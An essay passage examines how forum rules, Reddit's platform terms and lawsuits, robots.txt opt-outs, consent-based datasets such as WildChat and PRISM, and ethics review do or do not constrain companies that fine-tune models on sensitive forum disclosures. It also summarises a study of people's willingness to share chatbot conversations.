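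### Forum rules and platform terms

Some forums require researchers to get permission. r/IndianCountry, a forum for Native Americans, has banned unauthorized research and given researchers a form to submit to the moderators. r/depression and r/SuicideWatch have required approval for research posts and surveys. As worded, that rule applies to a researcher recruiting participants on the forum, but not to a team that copies its posts for training data without telling anyone.

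Moderators can remove posts and ban accounts, but they can't stop anyone from downloading an archive. Their strongest sanction is publicity, which helped get the r/schizophrenia paper retracted and keep the Zurich experiment unpublished. Publicity is a much weaker threat to a company that never names its sources than to academics, who have to describe their data.

*Beyond the Individual* (2025) proposes a closer relationship, in which communities help oversee research and researchers give something back. This would suit a team building a tool for a particular forum, but it is harder to imagine for a developer that takes posts from thousands of forums at once. Reddit's moderators also cannot veto the licences the company sells.

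Reddit's own terms are stricter than most forum rules. Since 2023, its terms for outside developers have prohibited training AI on users' posts without the rights holders' permission. Reddit can still sell access to AI companies under the licence its users grant it, and says it requires these companies to respect deletions. Lorge and colleagues note that researchers must accept a data use agreement and that Reddit can refuse or revoke their access.

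Unlike moderators, Reddit can also sue. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company's bots had accessed the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputed the claims. Such lawsuits may discourage scraping, but Reddit brings them to protect its business. The woman has no say in whether Reddit enforces its terms or what settlement it accepts.

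### Signals to crawlers

Websites have used a file called robots.txt since the 1990s to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. Several AI developers now publish names that a site can list in the file to opt out of AI training. A site can block OpenAI's GPTBot, for example, or refuse to let Google train Gemini on its pages while still appearing in Google's search results. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, found that within about a year websites had closed off more than a quarter of the text from the most important sources in C4, a widely used training dataset.

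Crawlers don't always follow robots.txt. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, reported that the share of AI bot requests ignoring the file rose from 3.3 percent in late 2024 to 12.9 percent in early 2025. TollBit profits from concern about scraping, and many of those bots were fetching pages to answer a user's question, not to train a model. Duke University researchers who monitored bots in 2025 also found noncompliance. Bots complied less often with stricter instructions, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all.

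The robots.txt standard is voluntary. Developers that signed the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have promised to follow it when they crawl the web. Meta declined to sign the code. The promise doesn't cover posts that a developer gets from an old archive or buys from the platform.

Even if every developer obeyed robots.txt, the people whose disclosures are collected would have no say, because the site's owner writes the file. Reddit blocks most crawlers while licensing the same posts to companies that pay, so its file doesn't show what its users want. In 2025 the social network Bluesky proposed a setting that would let each user state whether they accept AI training. That is closer to consent, but developers would still have to choose to respect it.

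### Collections built on consent

Some researchers avoid these problems by asking people's permission before they collect anything. WildChat, for example, offered free chatbot access in exchange for conversations. Its makers warned that most of its users probably worked in or around technology, because they found the chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Developers have since fine-tuned models, including the Allen Institute's Tülu 3, on these conversations. The users did consent, but by agreeing to publication they permitted almost anything later developers might do with their conversations.

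PRISM, released in 2024, has more varied contributors. Its team paid 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers, which produced 8,011 conversations. Participants knew they were in a study and filled in surveys about themselves so others could see whose preferences the data contains. But they had to write in English and have an account with an online survey company, and most lived in richer countries. The team asked many of them to discuss their values or a controversial subject. PRISM is therefore good evidence of how people disagree about abortion or religion, but it contains few messages from people in crisis.

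With data donation, people contribute records they already have. In Europe they can request a copy of their data from a company, use software on their own computer to look through it, remove what they don't want to share and send the rest to researchers. ShareLM, a browser extension, does something similar for chats and lets users delete a conversation before it uploads. Donors decide what to share after they know what they said, which solves one of the main problems with a setting chosen in advance. They may still donate someone else's secrets, such as a husband's diagnosis.

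Another option is to pay people for material that exposes nobody. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) used fictional scenarios to test how models give advice. Its raters received £9 an hour, learned about the risks from a consent form and could withdraw. Paying people to disclose real traumas would be more troubling, since those who most need the money would have the most reason to reveal something they later regret.

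Communities can also govern data together. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition software from recordings that Māori speakers contributed. It holds the recordings as a guardian for the community and licenses them only for uses that benefit Māori people. A survivors' forum could adopt a similar arrangement, but it would need money, legal help and a fair way to make decisions. Te Hiku was also an established organization that the speakers knew and trusted, and few groups of pseudonymous strangers have one.

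### What makes people willing to take part

*Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, a 2026 study by Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, suggests which conditions matter most to potential contributors. They recruited US adults through an online survey platform and analysed the answers of 157. Each participant read 12 invitations to imaginary studies in which they would talk to a chatbot about either medical advice or films. The invitations also varied in who ran the model, how long researchers would keep the data and what they would do with it.

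Participants accepted 61 percent of the invitations. Anonymity made the biggest difference. About 40 percent were willing if the conversation would be linked to their name and email address, about 60 percent if it was partly anonymized, and over 80 percent if fully anonymized. People were also more willing if researchers promised to contact them about later uses of their data. The team attributes this to explicit consent, but on average a simple notice did as well as the chance to opt in or out.

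Stronger consent mattered more when the data was riskier. When researchers would use medical conversations to make the model more accurate, participants reported feeling safer and more trusting if they could opt in to later uses. This case is the closest to fine-tuning on disclosures, so the average result is a poor argument for only notifying people.

Participants were more willing to take part if the model would use their data to tailor its answers to them, and they thought a study more appropriate if it used their data to make the model more accurate. But the invitations mentioned these benefits and not the risk that a model might memorize what participants said, and fewer than half of the participants knew that models train on what users type. Alzughbi and colleagues warn against treating people's indifference as permission to weaken protections.

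The study measured what people said about hypothetical invitations, and nobody had to reveal an illness. The participants had also already chosen to take surveys for money. The "fully anonymized" invitations included a promise that nobody could trace the conversation back to the participant, which researchers can rarely guarantee for free text. Since the team thinks partial anonymity is often the best they can offer, 60 percent is a more realistic figure than 80, and the share could be lower still for trauma.

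### Where commercial fine-tuning falls outside

Almost all the rules for researchers, forums and platforms give even public posts some protection, discourage identifying the writers and give some weight to whether a post has been deleted. They differ mainly on permission, since an ethics board may approve a study that a forum's moderators would refuse. They also differ in how far they bind a company that fine-tunes a product on forum posts.

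| Rule | Who has to follow it | Usual penalty | Does it bind the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US human-subjects rules | Government-funded researchers and, in practice, most US universities | Loss of approval or funding | Normally not |
| AoIR guidelines | Nobody | None | No |
| Journal and conference rules | Authors | Rejection or retraction | Only if it publishes a paper |
| Datasheets | Authors, where a conference or employer asks | Usually none | Rarely |
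| Forum rules | Researchers who use the forum | Bans and bad publicity | In principle, but moderators may never find out |
| Platform terms | Users, developers and licensees | Loss of access, or a lawsuit | Yes, though a licence can permit training |
| robots.txt | Nobody, apart from companies that have promised to | Blocking or bad publicity | Only when it crawls the web itself |

Even with federal funding, a company could escape the human-subjects rules, which define research as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to general knowledge. A company improving its chatbot can say that it is only developing a product. Projects can also go unreviewed when a company works with a university. Facebook once altered what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds to test whether it affected their emotions, and published the results with Cornell University researchers in 2014. Cornell's review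 board decided that it didn't need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment and Cornell's researchers had seen only the results.

So a company could license the woman's thread from Reddit, fine-tune a model on it and publish nothing. It would still have legal duties in some places and have to follow its contract with Reddit, but no ethics board would review the project, no journal would ask about consent, and the forum's moderators would probably never hear of it.
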